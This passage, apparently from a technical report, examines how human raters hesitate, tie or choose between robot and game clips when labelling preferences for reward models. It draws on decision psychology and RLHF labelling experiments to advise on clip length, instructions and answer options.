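In another of Dhar's studies, 30 students thought aloud while choosing. When faced with two equally attractive products, those who put off the decision voiced an average of 2.6 favourable thoughts about one and 2.4 about the other, while those who chose voiced 2.6 about their choice and 1.4 about the alternative. Dhar concluded that people defer when neither option is clearly better, however many trade-offs the choice involves. If this also holds for clips, "cannot tell" may reflect a small difference in value as easily as a clash of criteria.

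Dhar also found that students who first rated how each feature affected their choice deferred 17 points more often than students who only read the descriptions. Practice at putting a money value on the trade-offs had the opposite effect and weakened the link between how close the options were and how often people deferred. This would be expected if some of the hesitating shoppers had preferences they had not yet worked out. Asking raters about separate features could therefore increase hesitation before reducing it.

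*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2022) casts doubt on whether all of these results replicate. It reports 40 replications, with 26,703 participants in total, covering Tversky and Shafir's comparisons and Dhar's comparison of one option with two. People may still hesitate over conflicting criteria, but given these findings, a designer shouldn't read the rate of "cannot tell" answers as a measure of conflict.

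A no-preference option might also draw answers away from one kind of option, such as the compromise, more than from others. Evangelidis tested this in nine preregistered replications of earlier consumer studies and found no systematic pattern. This is mildly reassuring, although shoppers who buy nothing may behave differently from raters who answer "no preference" and move on to the next pair.

### What people do when they have to choose

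Evidence suggests that people forced to choose between incomparable options choose systematically rather than at random, which can bias the data as well as add noise. In 1975, Paul Slovic asked people to fill in a missing amount so that two gift packages, each containing cash and coupons, became equally attractive. A week later he asked them to choose between the packages. Shafir and colleagues report that 88% chose the package that was better on whichever component they considered more important.

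Suppose raters of the walking robot behave the same way and all consider speed more important. They would choose the fast clip 88% of the time over a slow clip they had judged equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 88% choice rate corresponds to a return gap of about 2 between the clips. The reward model would therefore assign speed considerably more value than the raters do.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Shafir and colleagues describe a custody case in which one parent was average in every respect, while the other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income but also health problems and frequent work travel. When asked which parent should receive custody, 64% of participants chose the second parent, but 55% of another group chose the same parent when asked who should be denied custody. People seem to give more weight to good points when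 selecting and to bad points when rejecting. The fast, swaying robot also has pronounced good and bad points. A designer can look for the same effect by asking half the raters which clip is better and the other half which is worse.

### Separating indecision from indifference

Economists have looked for ways to recognise indecision from choices alone. In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok observed that if someone is indifferent between two options, any third option that beats one also beats the other. This need not hold if the person is undecided, so A+ can beat A without beating B.

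Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people choose between lotteries or postpone the choice at a small cost. Someone indifferent between the lotteries should pick either one and save the money. Enough people paid to postpone that the researchers judged preferences to be "significantly incomplete". This conclusion assumes that people paid because they couldn't rank the lotteries, but they might instead have expected to learn something before the later session, or liked keeping their options open.

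In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) had one group choose among real goods every time, while another group could defer at a small cost. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. Their choices and deferrals together also supported a model of dominant choice, in which people pick an option only when it beats all the others. Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to labelling because it suggests that a no-preference option makes the remaining answers more reliable. Part of the gain probably comes from people skipping choices they would have made inconsistently, so the more consistent data may also cover fewer hard cases.

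Later work treats indecision as one of several reasons for unsteady choices. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a mechanism that identifies which choices under uncertainty are compatible with broad classes of complete preferences. Many choices that violated the standard theory were also incompatible with more flexible ones. They conclude that people randomise deliberately because they are indifferent, want to hedge, or can't rank the options. A rater who alternates between A and B on repeated showings could be doing so for any of these reasons.

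### Why one number per clip is not enough

If the rater's two hesitations over the walking robot clips are recorded as ties, a standard reward model can fit them only by giving A the same return as B, and B the same return as A+. A and A+ must then have equal returns, which contradicts the rater's clear preference for A+. The model therefore cannot fit all three answers, however large its neural network.

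If the fitting program treats the hesitations as half labels and gives the three answers equal weight, the loss is lowest when B lies halfway between A and A+. The fitted model then predicts that raters prefer A+ to A 82% of the time, B to A 68% of the time and A+ to B 68% of the time. The rater expressed no preference in the last two pairs, but the model predicts a moderate one.

Forced choices can make the contradiction worse. A rater who always prefers A+ to A, but has no view on how either compares with B, might pick B over A+ on one occasion and A over B on another, so that the answers form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same problem in the career example. Someone who switches from law to music and then to a slightly worse legal career can defend each move, but ends up with a worse career than the one they started with.

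### Scoring the criteria separately

An alternative is to keep one score per criterion and admit that the weights are not fixed. Write w for the weight on speed and 1 − w for the weight on steadiness:

total = w × speed + (1 − w) × steadiness

Suppose the rater considers any w from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable. One clip ranks above another only if its total is higher at every weight in that range. The table includes a fourth clip, A++, in which the robot is even faster.

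| Clip | Speed | Steadiness | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| A+ | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| A++ | 11 | 3 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

A+ beats A at every weight. B beats both A and A+ at w = 0.4 but loses to both at 0.6, so the rule does not rank B against either of them. A++ beats B at every weight, so a large enough gain in speed does allow the rule to rank the pair. Checking the two ends of the range is enough because the totals are linear in w.

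Under this rule, a "cannot tell" answer gives information about which weights the rater accepts. A and B have the same total at w = 0.57, so a rater who can't choose between them must accept some weights below 0.57 and some above it. The balance point for A+ and B is 0.44, so hesitating over both pairs means the rater's range extends from below 0.44 to above 0.57. Choosing A++ over B means the whole range lies above 0.36. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, planned a similar measurement with lotteries. People go down a list of choices and may defer some of them, and the deferred choices give a range of utilities instead of a single value.

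A forced choice would hide this range. *Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019) models people who have incomplete preferences and try to complete them. If a rater comparing the walking robot clips is pressed to answer and picks a weight at random between 0.4 and 0.6, they would choose A over B 14% of the time and A+ over B 78% of the time. A reward model fitted to these answers would place B well above A and A+ well above B, although the rater had no preference in either pair. So a shift in choice rates after a small improvement does not prove that the rater was using a single scale all along.

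Separate scores also help when an agent's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. The philosopher Caspar Hare raised the underlying puzzle in 2010. Suppose B+ is a version of B with a steadiness of 7.2 instead of 7. One robot produces A+ on half its attempts and B+ on the other half. A second robot produces B whenever the first produces A+, and A whenever the first produces B+. The rater can't rank the two robots on any single attempt. Hare argues that the first is still the better choice, since it is certain to deliver an improved version of one clip or the other. The first robot also has the higher average weighted total, with 5.66 against 5.20 at w = 0.4 and 5.94 against 5.30 at w = 0.6.

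This approach requires someone to know which criteria matter, and the reward model needs enough answers to learn a score for each. If raters also care about noise or wasted energy, a model with scores only for speed and steadiness will not correctly account for their hesitation.

The agent still has to act, and most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number. A designer can fix one weighting of the criteria before training, which gives the agent a definite goal but makes a choice that the raters did not make. The designer can also train several agents with weights spread across the range and compare how they walk. This takes more computation, but people can then judge whole walks across the room and see whether the swaying robot falls.

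## What studies of human raters have measured

The theories of noisy impressions and slow decisions predict that people hesitate more and make more mistakes as two clips get closer in value. Researchers have collected some data on this with clips of simulated robots and a simple driving game. Most of the experiments are small, and several are secondary checks in papers about training algorithms.

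### Agreement falls as the return gap shrinks

To count raters' mistakes, an experimenter needs a right answer for each pair of clips. Simulated tasks provide one because their designers have already written a reward function. The experimenter adds up the reward over each clip to get its return, picks pairs whose returns differ by a known amount, and checks how often raters choose the clip with the higher return.

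In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues had raters compare clips of simulated running and walking robots. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds (50 timesteps), and raters had to choose one from each pair. They labelled 60 pairs at each return gap, the difference in total programmed reward between the two clips. As the gap shrank, their choices matched the programmed reward less often.

One of the robots was a two-legged "cheetah", and raters were told to prefer the clip in which it moved faster. The task's reward is proportional to speed, up to 10 metres per second, so a return gap of 5 between two clips means an average speed difference of 1 metre per second. Raters only have to judge speed, so this task is close to a pure test of perception.

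In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues let raters skip a pair when neither clip was clearly better. Raters compared clips of a robot arm turning a dial, a robot arm hammering a nail, and a two-legged robot walking (the task "walker-walk"). The clips again lasted 1.5 seconds, with 20 pairs per return gap over three random seeds. The study measured the clarity ratio, which is the share of pairs on which raters stated a preference, and accuracy, which is the share of their labels that agreed with the programmed reward. Both rose as the return gap widened.

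The gaps were 10, 100 and 300 points for the two arm tasks, and 1, 10 and 30 for walker-walk. The scales differ because the maximum score per timestep is 10 points in the arm tasks and 1 in walker-walk. A 50-step clip can therefore score up to 500 points in the arm tasks and 50 in walker-walk, so the three gaps are 2%, 20% and 60% of the maximum in every task.

These results also show that programmed rewards are on the wrong scale for the Bradley-Terry formula. With a return gap of 10, the formula gives a 99.995% chance of choosing the better clip. Yet 10 was the smallest gap in the dial and hammer tasks, where raters had the most trouble. The formula could describe these raters only if the rewards were first divided by a large constant. A reward model fitted to human answers learns a suitable scale from them, but a scripted teacher, a program that stands in for the rater, would make almost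 no mistakes on these pairs if it put the raw rewards into the formula.

### Reasons for caution

In both papers, the raters were the authors. They knew the tasks and the hypothesis that small gaps make people hesitate. This matters most for the clarity ratio, because raters decide for themselves when to skip. Four researchers, Ni Mu, Yiqin Yang, Bo Xu and Qing-Shan Jia, co-wrote both papers, so the second experiment is not an independent replication of the first.

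Sixty pairs per gap give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If raters agree with the reward on half of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 13 percentage points either way. Near 90% agreement, it is about 8 points either way. A rise from 70% at one gap to 85% at the next would be only just detectable. Skipping widens the margin if accuracy covers only the pairs that raters answered. If they skip half of the 60 pairs, the margin at 50% agreement grows to 18 points. The accuracy figures are therefore least reliable at small gaps, where raters skip most. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 answered pairs per gap.

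Mu and colleagues attribute the mistakes to similarity, but a small difference in value between the clips would explain the results equally well. The experimenters did not separately control how similar the clips looked, unlike Tversky and Russo, who did so with rectangles.

The instructions in *CLARIFY* probably raised raters' agreement with the programmed reward. For the dial task, raters first compared how accurately the arm reached the dial, then how well the gripper closed, then how close the arm was to its target. These criteria are named after components of that reward, so the raters knew what the correct answer depended on. Raters with instructions as brief as those of Christiano and colleagues would probably agree with a programmed reward less often.

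### When the programmed reward is a poor standard

A rater can disagree with the programmed reward without having misjudged anything. This can happen even to raters who follow the instructions exactly, as the walker-walk task shows. Mu and colleagues told raters to choose the clip in which the robot stands more stably, and to consider speed only if stability is the same. The programmed reward combines the two differently. At each timestep it is

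reward = posture × (1 + 5 × speed) / 6

where posture and speed are scores between 0 and 1. A robot that stands perfectly upright without moving earns 0.17 per step, or about 8 over a clip. A robot that walks at the target speed with a slightly worse posture score of 0.9 earns 0.9 per step, or 45 over a clip. The instructions favour the motionless robot, while the reward favours the walking one by 37 points. That is more than the largest gap in the experiment. A rater who obeyed the instructions here would lower the measured accuracy, although nothing about the pair is hard to see.

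*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, reports a study in which five volunteers compared animations with each clip's total return displayed above it. In one kind of comparison that the paper illustrates, most of them chose the clip with the lower return. The paper's explanation is that behaviour with a high return can still look clumsy or indirect. Since the returns were on screen, the volunteers cannot have made this choice merely by failing to notice which clip's return was higher.

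The measured accuracy therefore mixes failures to see a difference with different opinions about what matters. Both probably contribute to the fall in agreement at small gaps. When the programmed reward barely distinguishes two clips, even a minor concern that the reward leaves out can decide the rater's choice. Neither paper reports showing raters the same pair twice, which would help to separate the two causes.

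### Raters look beyond the rewards in the clip

For their work on regret, Knox and colleagues collected data from crowd workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered them a fuller set of answers. They taught the workers a game in which a delivery van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game.

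The workers read instructions that expressed the points as dollars and played practice rounds. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long, by choosing "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to recognise but the best route would be hard to work out, a combination they consider typical of many tasks.

Only 50 of the 143 workers remain in the dataset. The researchers removed 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 more who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. They also excluded every "can't tell" answer, which left 1,812 answers on 1,245 different pairs. This filtering makes the remaining answers more useful for studying what informed raters care about, but unsuitable for estimating how often ordinary raters get an obvious pair wrong, because people were removed for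 making that mistake.

Knox and colleagues tested their claim that raters consider more than the return by comparing pairs of clips with the same return gap, first 1 point and then 2. For the start and end of each clip, they calculated the state value, which is the most reward the van could still collect from that position. At both gaps, raters' answers still varied with the change in state value over each clip, with rank correlations of about 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

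They also fitted a formula that gives separate weights to the start, the return and the end. Averaged over ten fits, it was

score = −0.18 × (value at start) + 0.34 × (return) + 0.32 × (value at end)

These scores replace the returns in the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters gave the value at the end almost as much weight as the return. The value at the start had about half as much weight, with a negative sign, because ending in a good position is less of an achievement if the van was already well placed.

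In two example pairs, every van starts from a position worth 40 points and drives on ordinary road. Crossing a coin cancels the penalty for the move.

| First clip | Second clip | Return gap | Predicted share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves towards the destination (return −3, value at end 43) | Three moves away from it (return −3, value at end 37) | 0 | 87% |
| Three moves towards the destination over coins (return 0, value at end 40) | Three moves towards the destination without coins (return −3, value at end 43) | 3 | 51% |

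The return gap is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard a pair is to compare. The first pair has no return gap, since both vans get the same return over their three moves, but it is easy because one van is plainly going the wrong way. The second pair has a return gap but is hard, because the van without coins gets a lower return during the clip and ends up correspondingly better placed, so raters have little reason to prefer either. A designer who used return gaps to remove difficult pairs would discard the first pair and keep the second.

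The formula leaves much of the variation in raters' answers unexplained. Knox and colleagues compared several models by their average cross-entropy loss on answers left out of the fitting. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69. The model using return alone had a loss of 0.62, the regret model 0.57, and the formula with three weights 0.55. A loss of 0.55 means that the model gave a typical answer a probability of about 58%. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because each "same" answer is scored as half a preference for each clip and so has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which return and regret favour different clips, so start and end positions may matter less in randomly chosen pairs.

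The same data cast some doubt on Christiano and colleagues' fixed allowance for random answers. When Knox and colleagues added such an allowance and estimated its size from their data, it did not improve the predictions of any of the three models. The result surprised them, but they had already removed the workers most likely to answer carelessly, so an allowance might still help with unfiltered raters.

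People also favour progress when they compare robot videos. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) recorded a robot arm that could already open a window, and took 20-timestep clips from different points in the task. Raters chose the clip that did more to achieve the goal, and tended to prefer later clips. They preferred a clip of the arm pulling the handle to one of it reaching for the handle, even though both showed expert behaviour.

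Luan and colleagues argue that comparing different stages of a task is mentally demanding and leads to ambiguous answers. Their result suggests another problem, at least for opening a window. If raters consistently prefer the later stage, the pairs are easy to answer, but the answers give little information about how to reach for the handle or pull it. Such pairs would still count as successes under the clarity ratio.

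How much raters consider the start and end of a clip also depends on how the experimenter asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the delivery game again and tried to steer people towards particular ways of judging. When they displayed each clip's return or regret, or trained people to judge by one of them, people's answers followed that measure closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant for some ways of judging but not others. The weights from the earlier study therefore describe raters under one set of instructions, and other instructions could make the same pair easier or harder to compare.

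### How often raters report no preference

The share of no-preference answers depends first on whether the experimenter allows them. In *PAWS* (2026), ten raters who were not authors each compared 50 pairs of videos for each of two tasks (pressing a button and opening a door), giving 500 answers per task. Raters had to choose one video from every pair, so there is no way to tell how many choices were guesses.

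The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* could press the space bar for "equal", but were instructed to avoid it and to consult the displayed return when unsure. A low rate of "equal" would therefore show that they followed instructions, not that the pairs were easy. The displayed return also makes the answers less useful as evidence, because raters who could not decide had a reason to follow the programmed reward.

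| Study | Raters | Answers collected | Answers allowed | Share without a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues, *S-EPOA* | The authors | 60 per return gap | First, second | None possible |
| Mu and colleagues, *CLARIFY*, pairs chosen by CLARIFY | The authors | 100 in each of three runs | First, second, skip | 37% |
| Mu and colleagues, *CLARIFY*, pairs chosen by OPRL | The authors | 100 in each of three runs | First, second, skip | 47% |
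| Knox and colleagues | 50 crowd workers | 1,812 after exclusions | Left, right, same, can't tell | "Can't tell": at most 28% |
| *PAWS* | Ten people, none of them authors | 500 for each of two tasks | First, second | None possible |

In the delivery game, at most 28% of answers were "can't tell". Fifty workers compared at most 50 pairs each, which gives at most 2,500 answers, and 1,812 were left after the researchers excluded "can't tell". The true share is lower if workers compared fewer pairs or if some answers were dropped for other reasons. The 28% does not include "same" answers, which stayed in the dataset.

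The two *CLARIFY* rates come from an experiment with the walking robot, separate from the one with fixed return gaps. This experiment compared two ways of choosing pairs. OPRL, the older method, selects pairs on which several reward models disagree, while CLARIFY favours pairs predicted to be clear to raters. Raters stated a preference on 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and 53% of OPRL's. The published averages and standard deviations match individual runs of 55%, 60% and 75% for CLARIFY, and 45%, 55% and 60% for OPRL. With this overlap and only three runs each, the difference could easily be due to chance. Under both methods, raters had no preference on more than a third of the pairs, even though they knew the task well and had detailed instructions.

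Raters who could skip pairs still sometimes disagreed with the programmed reward. Accuracy was 87% for CLARIFY's pairs and 67% for OPRL's. If these figures cover only the pairs that raters answered, then for every 100 pairs OPRL showed, about 36 answers agreed with the reward, 18 disagreed and 47 pairs went unanswered (rounded). If raters had guessed on every pair they skipped, agreement would have fallen from 67% to about 59% for OPRL's pairs and from 87% to about 73% for CLARIFY's. The actual fall might be smaller, because people who report seeing no difference can still do slightly better than guessing.

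These rates also provide a check on the scripted teachers that most experiments use in place of people. In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues programmed a teacher to skip a pair when the return gap was less than half the average return of a clip. They justified this rule with the finding that people hesitate when the gap is small. That finding supports the general shape of the rule, but not the choice of one half as the threshold. On walker-walk, the two kinds of rater skipped at quite different rates:

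| Method that chose the pairs | Skipped by the scripted teacher | Skipped by people |
|---|---|---|
| CLARIFY | 53% | 37% |
| OPRL | 84% | 47% |

The teacher skipped far more often than people did, especially on OPRL's pairs. The difference between the two methods was 31 percentage points with the teacher and 10 with people. The comparison is not exact, because both methods choose new pairs based partly on earlier answers, so people and the teacher saw different pairs. It still suggests that a threshold of half the average return overstates how often people skip on this task. An experimenter could set a more realistic threshold by measuring how often people skip at several return gaps and choosing the value that best reproduces those rates.

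## Preparing the clips, the instructions and the answer options

How often raters skip a pair depends partly on how the designer cuts the clips, words the instructions and labels the buttons. Researchers have tested only a few of these choices directly, so designers have to settle the rest with their own small trials.

### Cutting the clips

Longer clips show more of what the agent is doing, but they take longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues' reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. For a designer, the important measure is how much the model learns per minute of the rater's time.

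Suppose the two clips play side by side, and a rater needs their running time plus two seconds to take in the scene and press a key. In an hour, the rater can then compare about 1,030 pairs of 1.5-second clips, at 3.5 seconds per pair, or 450 pairs of 6-second clips, at 8 seconds per pair. An answer about the longer clips has to give the reward model 2.3 times as much information to be worth the extra time.

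Clips of 6 seconds might be easier to compare than clips of 1.5 seconds if one robot is steadily faster, because the difference in distance covered is four times as large. But a 6-second clip is also more likely to contain both a good stretch and a bad one, which the rater then has to weigh against each other. The reward model also has to learn which of four times as many moments led to the rater's answer.

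Published studies don't establish the best clip length. Christiano and colleagues report that longer clips of Atari games were often easier to compare because they gave more context than single frames, but this was an impression from running the experiments. Their controlled test compared 1.5-second clips with single frames, and only on simulated robots. A designer can try clips of one, two and four seconds on the same few dozen moments of behaviour, and compare how long raters take, how often they report no preference, and how often they give the same answer when shown the same pair again.

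Pairs are also easier to compare when both clips start from the same state, which is simple to arrange in a simulator that can save and restore its state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started both clips from the same square in most of their experiments with the delivery game. Knox and colleagues had found that raters take the van's starting position into account, and with a shared start that position counts equally for both clips.

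Some clips begin just after the decisive event. Christiano and colleagues told raters of Atari games to treat a clip that starts after the player's death as average play, but as definitely bad if even one frame might show the death. A rater could easily miss that frame, so it would be safer to start such clips a second earlier, when the death is clearly visible. The researchers also blacked out the score and, in a driving game, the speedometer, so that the reward model had to learn from the play itself. Raters should not see a running score either, unless the designer wants their choices to follow it.

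### Instructions and tie-breaks

Christiano and colleagues had contractors play an Atari game for five minutes before comparing clips of it, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only the events they saw in it, ignoring how many lives the player had left or which level it had reached. This matches a reward model that adds up rewards within the clip, but raters have to suppress their natural habit of considering where the agent will end up next.

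Instructions can also include a rule for combining good and bad moments. In Reacher, a simulated task, a robot arm must keep its tip near a target. Christiano and colleagues told raters that staying at a middling distance throughout is better than being near for a while and then far away. Without that instruction, raters would have had to invent their own rules, which might have differed.

Most of the instructions for simulated robots rank the criteria. In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues told raters judging a two-legged running robot to look first for an upright posture. If both robots were upright or neither was, "the tie breaker is the one moving faster to the right". For a four-legged walking robot, the order was posture, then speed, then body height. Mu and colleagues' *CLARIFY* likewise put stability before speed in its instructions for a walking robot.

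Such rules produce more answers because the rater knows what to do when criteria conflict. With the robot that carries a tray of full glasses, a rater who can't decide between a small spill and a long delay will answer at once if the instructions rank avoiding spills above speed. The answer then reflects the designer's ranking, not the rater's own view of the trade-off. The rule also applies to extreme cases the designer may not have had in mind, so the rater has to prefer a robot that takes an hour and spills nothing to one that takes a minute and spills a drop.

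Ranked criteria cause a further problem when the first one is a matter of degree. Two clips almost never match exactly on steadiness, so the tie-break would rarely apply unless raters allowed some tolerance. Christiano and colleagues therefore wrote "roughly tied" in their rules for two of the robots. For example, a rater might score steadiness out of 10, treat a difference of less than 1 as a tie, and then go by speed.

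| Clip | Steadiness | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| C | 7.0 | 3 |
| D | 6.2 | 5 |
| E | 5.4 | 7 |

C and D are roughly tied on steadiness, so the rater picks D, which is faster. D and E are also roughly tied, so the rater picks E for the same reason. But C is steadier than E by 1.6, so the rater picks C over E. The rater has followed the instructions and produced a cycle, a pattern the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1969. The Bradley-Terry model fits these three answers best by giving all three clips the same return, so the answers don't help it rank the clips, even though the rater was confident in each one.

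A yes-or-no question at the top of the list avoids this. "Did the robot fall?" sorts clips into two groups, and raters can rank the clips within each group by speed without creating a cycle. Christiano and colleagues' rule for the four-legged Ant comes close, since raters first check whether each robot is upright.

A tie-break should also use a criterion that the first rule doesn't already cover. For the running cheetah in *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues told raters to choose the faster robot and, if the speeds were similar, the one that had travelled further. All the clips last 1.5 seconds, so the robot that travels further also has the higher average speed. The second rule therefore mostly repeats the first and would give little help to a rater who couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

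### Training raters and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far a designer can change the way people judge clips. They tried to get raters to judge by return (the points collected within the clip) or by regret (how far the driving in the clip falls short of the best possible). Each experiment had a control group that saw the ordinary question.

In the training experiment, people learned to calculate one of these measures and practised on three clips with feedback. They then compared three sets of six practice pairs. Between sets, they received corrections and instructions on which measure to use and which considerations to ignore. Each person then compared 50 pairs without feedback. In a follow-up experiment, people received the same training and then switched to an unfamiliar spaceship game. In the wording experiments, only the question changed. One of these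 experiments used a version of the delivery game with tunnels that send the van to a random place, so a good decision can turn out badly.

| What changed | Raters (changed group, control group) | Did answers move towards the intended measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Return shown with each clip | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Regret shown with each clip | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training to judge by return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
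| Training to judge by regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training on return, then a new game | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training on regret, then a new game | 10, 10 | No |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (return) | 9, 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret) | 9, 9 | Not significantly |
| The same question, with random tunnels | 10, 10 | Not significantly |
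| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" (expected result), with random tunnels | 10, 10 | Not significantly, but answers moved towards regret (p < 0.05) |

One of the reworded questions shifted people's answers towards a measure the researchers had not intended. The significance tests treat each answer as independent, but in the smaller experiments each group's answers came from nine or ten people, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. The weaker results are therefore less certain than their p-values suggest.

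Training on regret may have failed to carry over because it was tiring. People in that group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than people trained on return did. The training also had less room to improve answers, since the control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well.

The training experiment also suggests how instructions affect the rate of "can't tell" answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed these answers from the data, which left 497 of 500 answers in the group trained on return, 491 of 500 in the group trained on regret and 473 of 500 in the control group. The rates of "can't tell" were therefore 0.6%, 1.8% and 5.4%. The difference is in the expected direction, but one or two hesitant people could account for it. The researchers also asked the trained groups which path had the highest score by the measure they had learned, rather than which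 path they preferred, and that question has a correct answer even when the rater has no preference.

Raters may follow a rule that they don't accept. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked raters how often they had agreed with the rule they were given, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule and 4.2 for the return rule. The return group's answers fitted the return model well, but many of those answers did not reflect what the raters thought was better driving. The reward function learned from them also performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attributed this to the return model, which can fit the same answers with rewards that lead to different behaviour. A better fit between the answers and the model therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward is better.

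Training also takes time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observed that untrained people finished in about half the time, and paid them $3.75 instead of $7.50. Training adds relatively little time to a labelling effort of several hours, but for a single session of 50 pairs it takes as long as the labelling itself.

### Choosing which answers to allow

A designer can force a choice on every pair, add one or two no-preference options, or ask raters how strong their preference is. Each format records information that the others don't, and each gives careless raters a different way to avoid comparing the clips.

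| Answers | What they record | What they lose | How raters may misuse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second | A choice on every pair, including slight leanings | Whether the rater had a preference at all | Pressing one key throughout, or settling hard pairs by a private rule such as "faster wins" |
| First, second, "equal" | Ties | Whether the clips were equally good, looked the same or were better in different ways | Pressing "equal" to get past a hard pair |
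| First, second, "cannot tell" or "skip" | That the rater gave no judgement | Why not, and which pairs were equally good | Skipping every pair that needs thought |
| First, second, "equal", "cannot tell" | The difference between a judged tie and no judgement | The reason for "cannot tell" | Confusing the two when their definitions overlap |
| Graded, such as "much better" or "slightly better" | The strength of a preference | A common scale, since raters use the grades differently | Avoiding the ends of the scale, or using "slightly better" for a tie |

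Psychologists who study perception often force a choice because people differ in how readily they say "equal". Suppose three raters with the same eyesight each compare 100 pairs in which one clip is truly better by 1. As in the section on similar clips, their judgements have noise with a standard deviation of 1 per clip. The first rater must choose a clip. The second answers "equal" when their impressions of the two clips differ by less than 0.5, and the third does so when theirs differ by less than 1.5.

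| Rater | "Equal" | Right | Wrong | Share of choices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | 0 | 76 | 24 | 76% |
| Answers "equal" below 0.5 | 22 | 64 | 14 | 82% |
| Answers "equal" below 1.5 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 90% |

The cautious rater looks the most accurate but sees no better than the others. If forced to choose on the 60 pairs they called equal, this rater would get 40 right and 20 wrong, so those "equal" answers hide a fair amount of information. Comparing two sets of answer options by accuracy alone will likewise favour the one that lets raters skip more, so the comparison also has to include the number of pairs answered.

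This argument for forcing a choice assumes that one clip is better and that the rater faintly senses which one, so it doesn't apply to incomparable pairs. In Slovic's experiment with gift packages, most people chose the package that was better on the component they considered more important. Forced answers of this kind are distorted in a consistent way, so collecting more of them won't average out the distortion.

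Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work that treats preference labelling as a form of survey, and survey researchers have argued about "don't know" answers for decades. In the late 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about an obscure farm-trade bill that hardly any of them could have known about. Roughly three in ten gave an opinion when the question didn't mention "don't know", and about one in ten did when it offered that option. People with no view will often give one if they think they are expected to.

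Offering a "no preference" option can lose useful answers. In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments within household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often if they had less education or put little effort into answering, and more often late in the questionnaire. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. The researchers concluded that many people who choose "no opinion" could give a meaningful answer but prefer to avoid the work. A rater three hours into a session of similar clips may choose "no preference" for the same reason.

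Experiments with real goods give more support for a no-preference option. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who could defer made more consistent choices overall, and Evangelidis found no sign that deferral systematically takes choices away from one kind of product. Neither result transfers directly to clips, because a shopper who defers goes without the product, while a rater who skips a comparison loses nothing and saves a few seconds.

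This evidence supports letting raters decline to choose, but making that no easier than choosing. In their Atari instructions, though not in their robot instructions, Christiano and colleagues asked raters to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. This request probably reduces lazy skipping, but it also pushes raters who are honestly unsure towards "tie" or a guess. The paper doesn't report how often raters gave each answer, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

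If the form has both "equal" and "cannot tell", their definitions should not overlap. Christiano and colleagues define a tie by how the clips look, which leaves raters no clear answer for two clips that look different but are equally good. "Equal" works better as a judgement about value, meaning that the rater can see what happens in both clips and would be content with either.

A single "skip" button doesn't record why a rater skipped, so software that treats every skip as having the same cause can mislabel some pairs. In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues store a skipped pair as two clips too similar to compare, but the people in their experiments could skip any pair that was unclear. If a rater skipped the pair with the tray because it was hard to weigh a spill against a delay, the software would record two quite different clips as similar.

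Graded answers could separate a slight preference from an overwhelming one, which a plain choice can't do. But Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. Grades make consistency a problem again, because one rater may call a clip "much better" when another would call it "slightly better". The problem is smaller with two grades than with seven, and a designer can check each rater's use of the grades against that rater's answer times.

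Published datasets of preferences between language models' answers use several of these sets of answer options. Raters for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had to pick one of two answers and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The last grade still records a winner, but it doesn't show whether the rater found the answers nearly equal or was unsure which was better. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two unnamed models, lets them choose either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The "both are bad" option would be useful for clips from early training, in which neither robot does anything worthwhile and a rater might not want to call them equally good.

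### Asking which feature decided the choice

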